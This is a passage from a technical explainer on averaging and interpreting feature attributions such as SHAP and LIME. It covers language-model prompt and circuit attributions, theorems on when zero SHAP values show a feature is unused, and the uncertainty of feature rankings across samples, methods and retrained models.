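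Dreyer and colleagues tested the prototypes by trying to match new images to the right one within groups of eight similar animal classes. They matched 56% to 71% of images correctly, depending on the network. The rate was 25% to 42% when they used the channels' activations, which measure how strongly a pattern is present rather than how much it contributes to the prediction.

The main prototype for the class "carton" relied on a watermark. In a group of unusual images showing cats in cartons, the model used the cat as evidence for a carton. This group got its own prototype only with a larger number of prototypes, which the user has to choose. The fit becomes unstable when a class has few images.

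*Visual-TCAV* (2024) uses a simpler summary, such as the average attribution of the concept "striped" over about 200 photographs of zebras. Concepts can overlap, as "car" and "wheel" do, so their attributions do not add up to the prediction the way SHAP values do.

### Averaging over a language model's prompts

Large language models raise two further questions, what to treat as a feature and which output to explain, and Sarpong and Commey describe both as unsettled. The feature could be a token (a word or part of a word), a sentence or a whole document. The output could be the score of the next token, the probability of a whole response or whether the answer is correct.

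In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used parts of the prompt as columns. They asked six open models to write optimisation algorithms. Each prompt described the task, gave the code of an existing algorithm and its score, and told the model to refine the code or invent something new. For every token of code the model wrote, they calculated the attribution of each prompt token and converted the absolute values into shares that sum to 1. They then averaged the shares over the generated code, the tokens in each part of the prompt, and all prompts.

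| Model | Example code | Refine-or-invent instruction | Task description | Score of the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.23 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.68 | 0.79 | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.88 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.02 | 2.53 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The figures are average shares per token, in thousandths. In all six models, either the example code or the instruction had the most influence, and the existing algorithm's score had the least. Huang and colleagues conclude that the example code and the instruction had the most influence in every model, but the task description outranked the instruction in three.

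These averages use absolute values, so they don't show direction, and they don't account for length. In Gemma 3 27B, a 20-token instruction would have a total share of 5%, while 300 tokens of example code would have 31%. The columns are parts of the input, but the attribution method still needs access to the network's layers because it passes relevance back through them.

### What averaging internal features loses

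Other researchers average attributions over features inside the language model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks up the model's internal activity, to get 32,768 features that are easier to interpret. They trained simple classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and calculated SHAP values for the classifiers.

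The researchers then switched off individual features in 100 sentences and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". The table shows how strongly these changes correlated with the sentence's own SHAP values and with SHAP values averaged over many sentences, using a linear classifier.

| What the SHAP values had to predict | Same sentence | Average |
|---|---|---|
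| Size of the change, all selected features | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Size of the change, active features only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Direction of the change, active features only | 0.14 | −0.31 |

The average did badly in the first row because many features with high averages were inactive in any given sentence, and switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. Among active features, it was no worse at predicting the size of the change, but it still got the direction wrong. Signed SHAP values tend to cancel over a whole dataset, so some loss of direction is expected. Even the values for single sentences were weak predictors, perhaps partly because they explain the classifier rather than GPT-2.

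Averaging can also merge different ways of solving a task. A circuit is a small part of a network that can reproduce its behaviour on a task. To find one, researchers usually calculate an attribution for every connection between the network's components, average it over many prompts and keep the highest-ranked connections. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* on prompts from two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In the table, 1 means the circuit matches the full Llama 3.1 8B model and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

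| Prompts used to find the circuit | Result on addition | Result on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit worked well on both tasks, so its results didn't suggest that it combined two mechanisms. But it shared 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the boxes circuit. The problem can also occur within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, which differed in features such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other variant in only 43 pairs.

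To address this, they cluster the prompts by attribution and average only within each cluster. Clustering largely separated the two variants in the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked for the other. In the remaining pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also reports separate families of circuits, which mostly follow the prompt's wording template.

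### Choosing the size of an internal feature

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that how much circuits for different prompts have in common also depends on the size of the components. They made a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then looked for components that appeared in at least half of the circuits. These shared components made up a median of 89% of each circuit when the components were large, such as whole blocks of neurons, but only 4% when they were single neurons.

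The large components recur so often partly because the model uses them across tasks. Disabling a different task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own circuit. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points under one attribution method and 5.4 under another. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their task. Analysts face a similar trade-off with words, because common words appear in most documents but help little in distinguishing them.

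Grouping neurons is a possible compromise. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons that respond to the same parts of a prompt and have similar effects on the output. It calculates how similar two neurons are on each prompt and averages the results, so the words in different prompts do not have to match. A language model then describes each group.

For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the groups included one for Texas and one for saying "Austin", consistent with earlier manual analyses. Arora and colleagues scored the descriptions by how well another model could use them to predict what each group responded to and how it affected the output. The automatic descriptions were about as good as human ones for predicting what a group responded to (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and better for predicting its effect on the output (0.81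 and 0.65).

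## If a feature's attributions are all near zero, does the model ignore it?

A model's predictions can depend on a feature even if that feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly zero in every case that could occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved this with a constructed example. The result matters because researchers use mean absolute SHAP values to decide which features to drop. Observational SHAP can make the opposite error by assigning nonzero values to a feature that the model never uses.

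### A ring-shaped counterexample

In the example, the possible combinations of two features form a ring when plotted, so combinations in the hole or outside the ring never occur. The model depends on Feature 1, because two points on the ring can have the same value of Feature 2 but different outputs. Yet the interventional SHAP value of Feature 1 is zero everywhere on the ring, so its mean absolute value is zero too.

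This can happen because interventional SHAP draws hidden values without regard to the known ones, so many of the resulting combinations fall in the hole or the corners. The model's outputs there enter the averages, although no real case constrains them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose those outputs to cancel the effect of Feature 1 on the ring.

To find suitable outputs, the researchers divided the plane into a grid with one output per cell. SHAP values are linear in these outputs, so requiring a SHAP value of zero in every cell on the ring gives a set of linear equations. They then used a linear program, which optimises a quantity under linear constraints, to find the solution with the largest difference between two cells on the ring that share a value of Feature 2. The same procedure worked on a 3 × 3 grid with data in only four cells. When they also required zeros off the ring, they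 found no counterexample.

We can work through an even smaller case by hand. Suppose we add two features, H and K, to the four-feature example. They are independent of A, B, C and D but not of each other, and the model adds a term that depends on both:

| H | K | Share of cases | Term added to the output | SHAP value of H | SHAP value of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | −1 | 0 | −1 |
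| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Never occurs | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | Never occurs | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Never occurs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When K = 0, H decides whether the term is +1 or −1, but H still has a SHAP value of zero in every case that occurs. In the case H = 0, K = 0, revealing H before K moves the expected term from 0 to −1. This is the average of 1 and −3, where −3 is the term's value at H = 0, K = 1, a combination that never occurs. Revealing H after K moves the expected term from 0 to +1. The two changes cancel, and SHAP attributes to K a difference that H makes.

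In a ranking by mean absolute attribution, H would come last with a score of 0.00, below C and D at 0.50. Anyone who dropped H could no longer predict the sign of the term and would make an error of 1 in half of all cases.

Both examples were constructed deliberately. They show that a zero attribution does not prove the model ignores a feature, but not that misleading zeros are common in trained models. Raskutti and colleagues describe the same kind of cancellation in a causal version of SHAP, and also say they are not claiming it is common. Partial cancellation, which would make a useful feature's score too low but not zero, is harder to rule out because training data do not determine a model's outputs for combinations of feature values that never occur. Someone can also exploit this weakness deliberately by building a model that looks harmless under methods that query it outside the real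 data.

### When a zero is enough

Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a zero is conclusive if it holds over a larger set of inputs, which they call the extended support. It contains every combination of the values that the features take individually, whether or not the combination occurs. For H and K, it consists of all six rows of the table. Their first theorem is:

φᵢ(x) = 0 for every x in the extended support ⇔ f(x) = g(x₋ᵢ) for every x in the extended support

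Here x₋ᵢ means all the features except i, and g is some function of them. In words, a feature's SHAP values are zero throughout the extended support exactly when the model's output there can be calculated without that feature.

One direction is easy. If the output doesn't depend on feature i, revealing it never changes the expected output, so its SHAP value is zero. For the other direction, the proof splits the SHAP formula into two parts, φᵢ = Aᵢf − Bᵢf. The first part, Aᵢf, is a weighted average of the expected outputs for all sets of known features that include i. The second, Bᵢf, is the same average for the sets without i. The argument then runs as follows:

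1. If φᵢ is zero everywhere, Aᵢf and Bᵢf are equal.
2. Bᵢf can't depend on feature i, which is hidden in all of its terms. Aᵢf therefore can't depend on it either.
3. Applying Aᵢ to any function that ignores feature i gives another function that ignores it.
4. Aᵢ never turns two different functions into the same one. Together with step 3, this means that only a function that ignores feature i can produce a result that ignores it. So f ignores feature i.

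Step 4 is the hard part. One term of Aᵢf is the model f itself, with weight 1/d, from the set in which all d features are known. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use Lie theory, which deals with operations whose order matters, to show that the other terms can't cancel it. The proof fails on the ring because Aᵢf and Bᵢf are equal only at points on the ring, while the averages also use the model's outputs elsewhere.

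If every combination of feature values can occur, the extended support is the same as the data support, so zero attributions on the real cases are enough to conclude that the model ignores the feature.

### Shuffling the columns

SHAP values in practice are rarely all zero, so a second theorem covers small ones. It assumes that the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and that the SHAP values are both calculated and averaged over data in which the features are independent. If feature i then has a mean absolute SHAP value of at most ε, there is a function g that ignores the feature and satisfies:

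average of [f(x) − g(x₋ᵢ)]² ≤ d²ε

This average is also over the data with independent features. The factor d² comes from the weight of 1/d in the proof, where undoing Aᵢ can multiply an error by up to d, and the formula squares the error.

Creating such data is simple:

1. Shuffle each column of the data table separately. Each feature keeps its values but loses its connection to the others.
2. Run KernelSHAP on the shuffled table, using its rows both as the cases to explain and as the background data.
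3. Average the absolute SHAP values in each column.
4. Consider removing features with very small averages.

A third theorem applies directly to KernelSHAP and replaces ε with ε + η, where η is the gap between KernelSHAP's result on this sample and the result it would approach with unlimited data. The theorem holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values poorly.

The procedure works for H. After shuffling, a quarter of the rows have K = 1 and H equal to 0 or 1, and H's SHAP value in those rows is −2 or +2. H's score rises from 0.00 to 0.50, the same as K's.

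The guarantee is weak when there are many features. Predicting 0.5 for every case keeps the average squared error at or below 0.25, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(4d²). That is 0.0025 for 10 features and 0.00004 for 79, the number in the mortality model. The bound also covers only the average error on shuffled data. In the example, half of the shuffled rows contain a combination of H and K that really occurs, but with dozens of correlated features that share could be tiny, and the error on real cases could then be much larger than the average.

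Shuffling also changes what the score measures, from the size of a feature's contributions to real predictions to whether the model depends on the feature anywhere in the extended support, including for impossible inputs. An analyst using the new score may therefore keep a feature that never affects a real prediction, but this is usually a less serious mistake than dropping one that does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the method as a way to correct what researchers already do, and do not recommend it as a first choice for eliminating features.

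### Credit for a feature the model never reads

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example of the opposite error, in which a feature the model ignores gets credit. The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ takes two inputs and returns the first. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second is always a copy of the first. As with A and its unused copy E in the four-feature example, interventional SHAP gives the copy zero, while observational SHAP splits the credit equally between the two inputs.

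Averaged over the two orders, the observational value of x₂ is:

φ₂ = ½(x₁ − ½) + ½ × 0 = x₁/2 − ¼

The copy therefore gets +0.25 or −0.25, although the model never reads it.

This result is consistent with the Shapley axiom that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to the game, not to the model. In the observational game, x₂ contributes because it provides information about x₁. The axiom guarantees zero attribution for an input the model ignores only if the rule for hiding features ensures that such an input contributes nothing to the game, as the interventional rule does.

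Two features share credit more evenly as their correlation rises. Chen and colleagues explained the prediction of the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ when all three features equal 1, with each feature normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If the features are independent, their SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ, their observational SHAP values are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, which both equal 2.5 when ρ = 1.

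### Which version is right?

Janzing and colleagues defend interventional SHAP on causal grounds. They separate a person's actual characteristics from the numbers that someone enters into the program. Changing one of those numbers leaves the others as they were, whatever the relationship between the characteristics in the world. The hidden inputs should therefore keep their usual distribution:

E[ output | do(Xₛ = xₛ) ] = E[ f(xₛ, X₋ₛ) ]

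The "do" means setting the inputs in S to these values rather than observing them. The right-hand side is the interventional v(S), which requires only the causal knowledge that a program's inputs cause its output. Lundberg and Lee had treated this formula as an approximation to the observational one. Janzing and colleagues argue that it is the right quantity, and that efforts to improve it by conditioning on the known features were a mistake.

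The main objection, which Chen and colleagues attribute to Frye and colleagues, is that this version evaluates the model on impossible inputs. The ring example makes the objection more serious because it shows that such inputs can hide a real effect. They can also create a false one. Suppose we change the first two terms in the table for H and K from 1 and −1 to 0 and leave the rest unchanged. The term is now zero in every real case, but H still gets interventional SHAP values of −0.75 and +0.75 when K = 0.

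Observational SHAP handles H and K better. In the original table, it assigns +1, −1 and 0 to H in the three real cases and zero to K throughout. This is reasonable for real data, because anyone who knows H also knows K.

More generally, a feature whose observational SHAP values are all zero doesn't help predict the model's output on real data once the other features are known. If we multiply each output by the feature's SHAP value and average over all cases, we get a weighted sum of increases in the variance that the known features explain, with one term for every set of features already known. Learning another feature can't reduce the explained variance, so no term is negative. If all the SHAP values are zero, the sum is zero, so every term must be zero, including the one for which all the other features are known. But this argument requires the true conditional distributions, which are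 hard to estimate.

Chen and colleagues say the choice depends on the purpose. They suggest that the observational version could reveal when a model relies indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its developers left out, but note that checking correlations can also reveal this.

In a search for genes that affect a drug response, another solution was to change the model. An elastic net tends to share weight among correlated features, so the attribution method doesn't need to spread credit among them. Analysts can then use interventional SHAP and still find the related genes.

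A third position is that neither version captures real causes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) argues that if one feature causes another in the world, an intervention on the first should also change the second. In the example with the copy, if x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ has no effect on x₁, and x₂ gets zero. If x₂ causes x₁, they share the credit equally. A related proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, uses only orders in which known causes come before their effects, so x₂ would get all the credit in the second case. Both methods require knowledge of the causal structure, which people often lack when they turn to a black-box model.

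*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) is more pessimistic, and argues that Shapley values have limited meaning for non-additive models even when the features are independent and the two versions agree. C and D illustrate the problem. When both equal 1, C has an attribution of 0.5, but changing C to 0 would lower the output by 2. The attribution is C's fair share of a joint effect, and it is a poor guide to the effect of changing C.

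### Choosing features by their Shapley values

Even if everyone agreed on how to hide features, a high Shapley value wouldn't show that a feature is worth keeping. *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021), by Fryer and colleagues, uses simple invented games to argue that the Shapley axioms can work against feature selection.

The symmetry axiom gives equal players equal shares, so duplicate features split the credit. Suppose two features are exact copies, and either one would reduce a model's error by 16. A third, independent feature would reduce it by 6. The Shapley values are 8, 8 and 6, so someone who keeps the top two features will keep both copies and reduce the error by 16. Keeping one copy and the third feature would have reduced it by 22. If either copy reduced the error by 10 instead of 16, each would get 5, and the third feature would rank first despite being the least useful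 by itself.

A Markov blanket is a set of features that, once known, makes all other features uninformative about the outcome. A Markov boundary is a blanket that would stop being one if any feature were removed. Ma and Tourani (2020) show in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* that a set of features is optimal for prediction exactly when it is a Markov blanket. This assumes that the learning algorithm can represent any relationship and that the performance measure rewards only accurate probabilities.

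Shapley values can be positive for features outside the Markov boundary. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses a chain in which X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and X₃ affects the outcome. X₁ has a variance of 1, and each step adds noise with the same variance. The table shows how much of the outcome's variance each feature explains when it is added first and when it is added last.

| Feature | Added when first | Added when last | Shapley value | Smallest contribution |
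|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| X₂ | 2 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| X₃ | 3 | 1 | 1.83 | 1 |

Once X₃ is known, the other features add nothing, but they still have positive Shapley values because they are useful in orders where X₃ comes later. In *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman question why the importance of a feature should depend on all these smaller models, which nobody intends to use. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. Reyero Lobo and colleagues say that giving importance to irrelevant features undermines the use of Shapley values for feature selection and scientific discovery.

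Zheng and Raskutti solve this by replacing the average with the minimum, shown in the last column of the table, and keeping only features whose minimum is above zero. This correctly selects only X₃. The method assumes null monotonicity, which means that a feature that adds nothing to one set of features also adds nothing to any larger set.

The interaction in the four-feature example violates this assumption. C explains no variance by itself but adds 1 to the explained variance once D is known. The smallest contributions of C and D are both zero, so the method would discard both features. Zheng and Raskutti derive null monotonicity from a standard condition that rules out independence due to exact cancellation. The example breaks that condition because C's effects average to zero only when D is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

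### The critique from logical relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva reject Shapley values for a different reason. They start from formal explanations. Each is a set of feature values that guarantees a prediction whatever values the other features take, and removing any feature from the set would break that guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one such explanation. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that irrelevant features can get larger Shapley values than relevant ones.

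This can happen in a model with two inputs, U and W. The model outputs 1 whenever U = 1. When U = 0, it outputs 4 if W = 0 and 0 if W = 1. All four combinations are equally common, so the mean output is 1.5.

When U = 1 and W = 1, U is relevant and W is not, because U = 1 guarantees an output of 1. But U has a SHAP value of 0 and W has a SHAP value of −0.5. Revealing U first lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, and revealing it after W raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, so the two changes average to 0. Revealing W first lowers the expected output by 1, and revealing it after U has no effect, so the changes average to −0.5.

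One reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. SHAP explains why the output of 1 is below the mean of 1.5, and W = 1 is informative about that because it rules out the output of 4. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply because it finds no way to interpret the numbers that would not mislead people making decisions. That paper and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) also cite an influential earlier justification of Shapley values, according to which the contributions would reflect any effect a feature might have on the output.

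The critique is convincing against anyone who takes a zero in one explanation to mean that the feature had no influence on the prediction, but less convincing against a global score. U's SHAP values in the four cases are 0, −1, 0 and 1, so its mean absolute value is 0.5. This mean could not have been zero, because all the combinations occur and the first theorem of Bhattacharjee and colleagues applies. However, W scores 1.0 and so ranks above U, even though only U can determine the prediction by itself.

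### What low and high scores justify

The conclusions below assume exact SHAP values. Estimates from a sample add uncertainty of their own.

| Result | What follows | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional values are zero in all real cases | The model's real predictions do not depend on the feature, if every combination of values can occur | Otherwise, the feature may still matter |
| Interventional values are zero throughout the extended support | The model's output does not depend on the feature there | The feature may still affect the outcome in the world |
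| The mean absolute value is small on shuffled data | Some function without the feature approximates the model on such data | The bound grows with d², and errors on real cases may be larger |
| Observational values are zero in all real cases | The other features determine the model's real predictions | The model may still read the feature |
| Some interventional values are not zero | The model reads the feature | It may matter only for impossible inputs |
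| Some observational values are not zero | The feature carries information about the output | The model may not read it |

Leave-one-feature-out tests more directly whether a new model would be less accurate without the feature, which none of these results shows. Raskutti and colleagues point out that its score is zero exactly when the best model of the chosen type loses no accuracy without the feature. The test would have shown that dropping H was a mistake. When features are correlated, analysts should also test removing them together, because a model can do without either of two identical features but not both.

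## How much does the summary depend on the sample, the method and the trained model?

Software usually prints a feature ranking without error bars, but repeating the analysis can put the features in a different order. There are five possible reasons:

| What changes | How to check | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| The predictions explained | Test or resample the rows of the matrix | Yes, if the analyst explains more predictions |
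| The background data | Repeat with another background sample | Yes, if the background sample is larger |
| Random error in each attribution | Explain the same prediction again | No, but more runs of the model do |
| The attribution method | Compare rankings from different methods | No |
| The trained model | Retrain it, or study all equally accurate models | Only partly |

### The predictions explained

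Suppose we explain 100 random cases from the four-feature example, with exact attributions. A's attribution always has a size of 1, so A scores 1.00 in every sample. B's score depends on k, the number of rows in which B = 1:

score of B = [9.5k + 0.5(100 − k)] / 100 = 0.5 + 0.09k

On average k is 5, which gives B its correct score of 0.95. If k is 6 or more, B overtakes A, which happens in about 38% of samples. The standard error of B's score, which measures how much it typically varies between samples, is about 0.20, or four times the gap between the two features' correct scores. A's standard error is zero.

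It takes a lot of data to reliably rank features that are this close. B still comes first in about 21% of samples of 1,000 cases and 0.6% of samples of 10,000.

Analysts normally estimate the standard error from the sample, but this estimate can be badly wrong for a rare feature. In a sample of 50 cases, there is an 8% chance that none has B = 1. B's attribution is then −0.5 in every row, so its score is 0.50 with an estimated standard error of zero.

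Feature rankings for real models change in the same way. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, trained boosted trees to predict bike rentals and drew 1,000 samples of 50 cases. One ranking occurred in 69.4% of the samples. Another, which ordered "working day" and "month" differently, occurred in 29.1%.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

Neuhof and Benjamini developed a way to calculate a range of plausible ranks for each feature. It needs only the attribution matrix:

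1. Take the absolute values of the attributions. For every pair of features, subtract one column from the other.
2. Use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. The test statistic is t = d̄ / (s / √n), where d̄ is the average difference, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of rows.
3. Make the tests stricter to allow for the number of pairs, so that the chance of even one false result stays below 5%.
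4. A feature's best possible rank is one plus the number of features that are significantly more important. Its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number that are significantly less important.

The table applies this to samples from the four-feature example in which exactly 5% of the rows have B = 1.

| Rows explained | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1–2 | 1–4 | 2–4 | 2–4 |
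| 1,000 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 3–4 |

With 100 rows, B could have any rank, although its score is almost twice C's. C and D stay tied however many rows we add, because their attributions have the same size in every row. In one of Neuhof and Benjamini's models, 31 of 118 features tied with a score of zero, so each could have any of the last 31 ranks.

In simulations, the intervals contained all the true ranks almost 100% of the time, compared with a target of 90%, so they are wider than necessary. Simpler intervals, based on recalculating the ranking for resampled rows, missed the target in some conditions. However, Neuhof and Benjamini warn that their own guarantee can fail when a few attributions are extremely large, and B's column shows how that can happen.

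### The background data

Now suppose we explain all 800 rows but use only 100 random rows as background data. Interventional SHAP gives B an attribution of 10(B − b), where b is the share of background rows with B = 1. Averaging the absolute values gives B a score of 0.5 + 9b, the same formula as before, so B again has a 38% chance of scoring higher than A. Explaining more rows would not help, because every attribution depends on the same background sample.

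In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) checked their background sample on the Adult census data. SHAP values should add up to the model's output minus its mean output. The researchers measured how far the totals were from that difference when they used only part of the training data as background. The error levelled off at about 50 rows, and they used 500 to be safe.

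A rare feature can need more background rows. In the four-feature example, B's score still has a standard error of 0.09 with 500 rows. A check on the total can also miss errors in individual features that cancel each other out.

### Random error in the attributions

Methods such as KernelSHAP use random sets of features, so the same prediction can get a different explanation each time. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests for whether the top ranks would survive if this random error were removed. They also estimate how many random samples each of two features needs before a test can separate them:

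n = [ z / (φᵢ − φⱼ) ]² × (σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

Here φᵢ and φⱼ are the estimated attributions, σᵢ and σⱼ are the standard deviations of the features' contributions across samples, and z is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. Halving the gap between two attributions quadruples the number of samples needed.

For the row with A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and D = 1, A contributes 1 in every order, while C contributes 0 or 1 with equal probability. The formula gives about 4 samples for separating A's attribution of 1 from C's 0.5, and would give 384 if the gap were 0.05. No number of samples could rank B, C and D by size in this row, because their attributions of −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 are equal in magnitude.

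Goldwasser and Hooker tested neural networks on five datasets. They explained each of 30 predictions per dataset 50 times, and their tests' error rate never exceeded the chosen limit. On a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features, the test at a 5% error rate could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the predictions. At a 20% error rate, the median number of confirmed ranks was only two.

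Adding samples until a test succeeds would raise the error rate, because every extra test is another chance to be wrong. One of the algorithms avoids this by discarding the old samples for two features whenever it fails to separate them, then drawing new ones. This concentrates the sampling on features that are close in importance. For one person in the Adult data, marital status ranked first so clearly that it needed only the initial 100 samples.

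These results are for single predictions. Averaging over many predictions removes only part of the error, because taking absolute values turns errors in both directions into extra importance. If a feature's true attribution is zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average absolute value will be about 0.08, however many predictions we include. Reducing this bias requires more samples for each prediction.

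### The φ-Table

A feature can have a reliable rank but no reliable direction. The φ-Table, in which Kim and colleagues set a linear model's coefficients beside the SHAP ranking, can reveal this. After selecting the highest-ranked features, the method fills in the other columns as follows:

1. Rescale the selected features and the model's outputs to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fit a linear regression. The sign of each coefficient gives the direction.
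2. Calculate a standard error, a 95% confidence interval and a p-value for each coefficient. The standard errors allow the linear model to be less accurate for some cases than for others. They also give extra weight to errors on unusual cases, because such cases pull the fitted line toward themselves. If the interval includes zero, the direction is "ambiguous".
3. Calculate fidelity, the share of the variance in the black box's outputs that the linear model reproduces.
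4. Draw new samples from the explained cases with replacement, refit the regression to each one, and measure how much the coefficients change.

For resample b, the relative change in the coefficients is:

D = ‖β⁽ᵇ⁾ − β‖ / ‖β‖

β is the original list of coefficients, and ‖β‖ is its length as a vector. Stability is the average of 1/(1 + D) over all resamples. It is 1 if the coefficients never change and 0.5 if they always change by as much as their own length.

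The table below shows some of these columns for a random forest that predicts house prices in California.

| Feature | SHAP importance | Coefficient | 95% interval | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 | 0.99 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 | 0.15 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 | 0.98 |
| Longitude | 0.099 | −0.574 | −0.606 to −0.541 | 0.98 |
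| House age | 0.081 | 0.146 | 0.133 to 0.158 | 0.97 |

Average occupancy ranks second, but its coefficient is close to zero and changes a lot between resamples. An analyst who saw only the ranking might have looked for a simple upward or downward effect.

In the first of four experiments, Kim and colleagues used artificial data in which some features had a clear direction and others mattered only through curved effects or interactions. The table always gave the correct sign for the features with a direction, but about 56% of the top-ranked features had no direction.

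The second combined real inputs from seven datasets with simulated outcomes. The researchers compared each coefficient with the one they got by fitting the regression to the whole dataset. The 95% intervals contained the whole-dataset coefficient at least 97% of the time on six datasets but only 75% of the time on the California data.

The other two experiments used the real outcomes and showed that fidelity and stability can differ. For bike rentals, the linear model reproduced only 40% of the variance in the outputs, but its stability was 0.89. For California house prices, fidelity was 0.78 and stability only 0.64. Strong correlation between features is one possible cause of low stability, because a linear model can shift weight between two almost identical features with little effect on its predictions.

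The φ-Table gives no interval for a feature's SHAP importance or rank, so readers could not tell from it that A and B are nearly tied. Its coefficient intervals also treat the selected features as fixed, although another sample might have selected different ones. A feature's direction can be "ambiguous" even in a large sample if the feature has no overall direction. In the four-feature example, this is true of C, whose interval with all 800 rows is about −0.03 to 0.03. More data would only narrow that interval around zero.

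### SHAP and LIME on the same model

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compared global rankings from SHAP and LIME for a model that predicts loan defaults. The SHAP ranking used 100 explained cases and the LIME ranking used 50. Eight features appeared in both top tens, which is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem because the model has only 17 features. Two random top tens would share about six features on average, and at least eight about 5% of the time.

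LIME and SHAP agreed only weakly on the order of the eight shared features, with a Kendall's τ of 0.43. This statistic is the number of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (20 − 8)/28. With so few features, this much agreement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked only eleventh under SHAP.

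Some of the disagreement may come from the small samples, but the methods also measure different things. LIME's coefficients measure the effect of changing a feature, whereas SHAP values also depend on how far the feature's current value is from its average. In the four-feature example, if LIME's linear models correctly predict the effect of changing any single feature, their coefficients have a size of 10 for B and 2 for A, C and D in every row. Even with unlimited data, LIME would then put B far ahead, while SHAP would put A slightly ahead.

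Pratama and Tseng had planned to average the two sets of scores to get a more reliable ranking, but they conclude that averaging two rankings in different orders does not produce a consensus. They suggest combining only the lists of important features. The type of model made less difference than the attribution method. SHAP rankings of the system's five models shared 86% of their top ten features on average, with a τ of 0.78.

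They also report that income's SHAP values had their more common sign in only 53% of cases, and describe income's direction as close to a coin flip. But the sign of a SHAP value is a poor test of whether a direction is stable. In the four-feature example, raising A always raises the output by 2, but A's attribution is positive in exactly half of the rows because its sign depends on whether A is above or below its average.

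When two rankings disagree, a separate test can help. *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) applies two such tests to models that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas. The tests measure how often changing one feature changes the predicted class (necessity), and how often giving other cases that feature's value produces the target class (sufficiency). Features that LIME or SHAP ranked higher did not always score higher on these tests.

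This doesn't necessarily mean the rankings were wrong. In the four-feature example, if we label outputs above 5 as "high", B alone determines the label, even though A has the higher mean absolute attribution for the numerical output.

### Equally accurate models

Retraining can produce a model that is just as accurate but relies on different features. Laberge and colleagues give an example with five neural networks trained on the same artificial data. In the case they explained, features X₁ and X₂ had equally large effects on the outcome. X₂ had the larger SHAP value in four of the networks, and X₁ had the larger value in the other. Averaging the networks would rank X₂ first, although the network that ranked X₁ higher was the second most accurate.

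Their solution is to consider every model of a given type whose error is below a chosen limit, and to keep only the statements on which all of them agree. Such a collection is known as a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a single prediction, the method works as follows:

1. Check whether each feature's attribution has the same sign in every model. Drop the features for which it does not.
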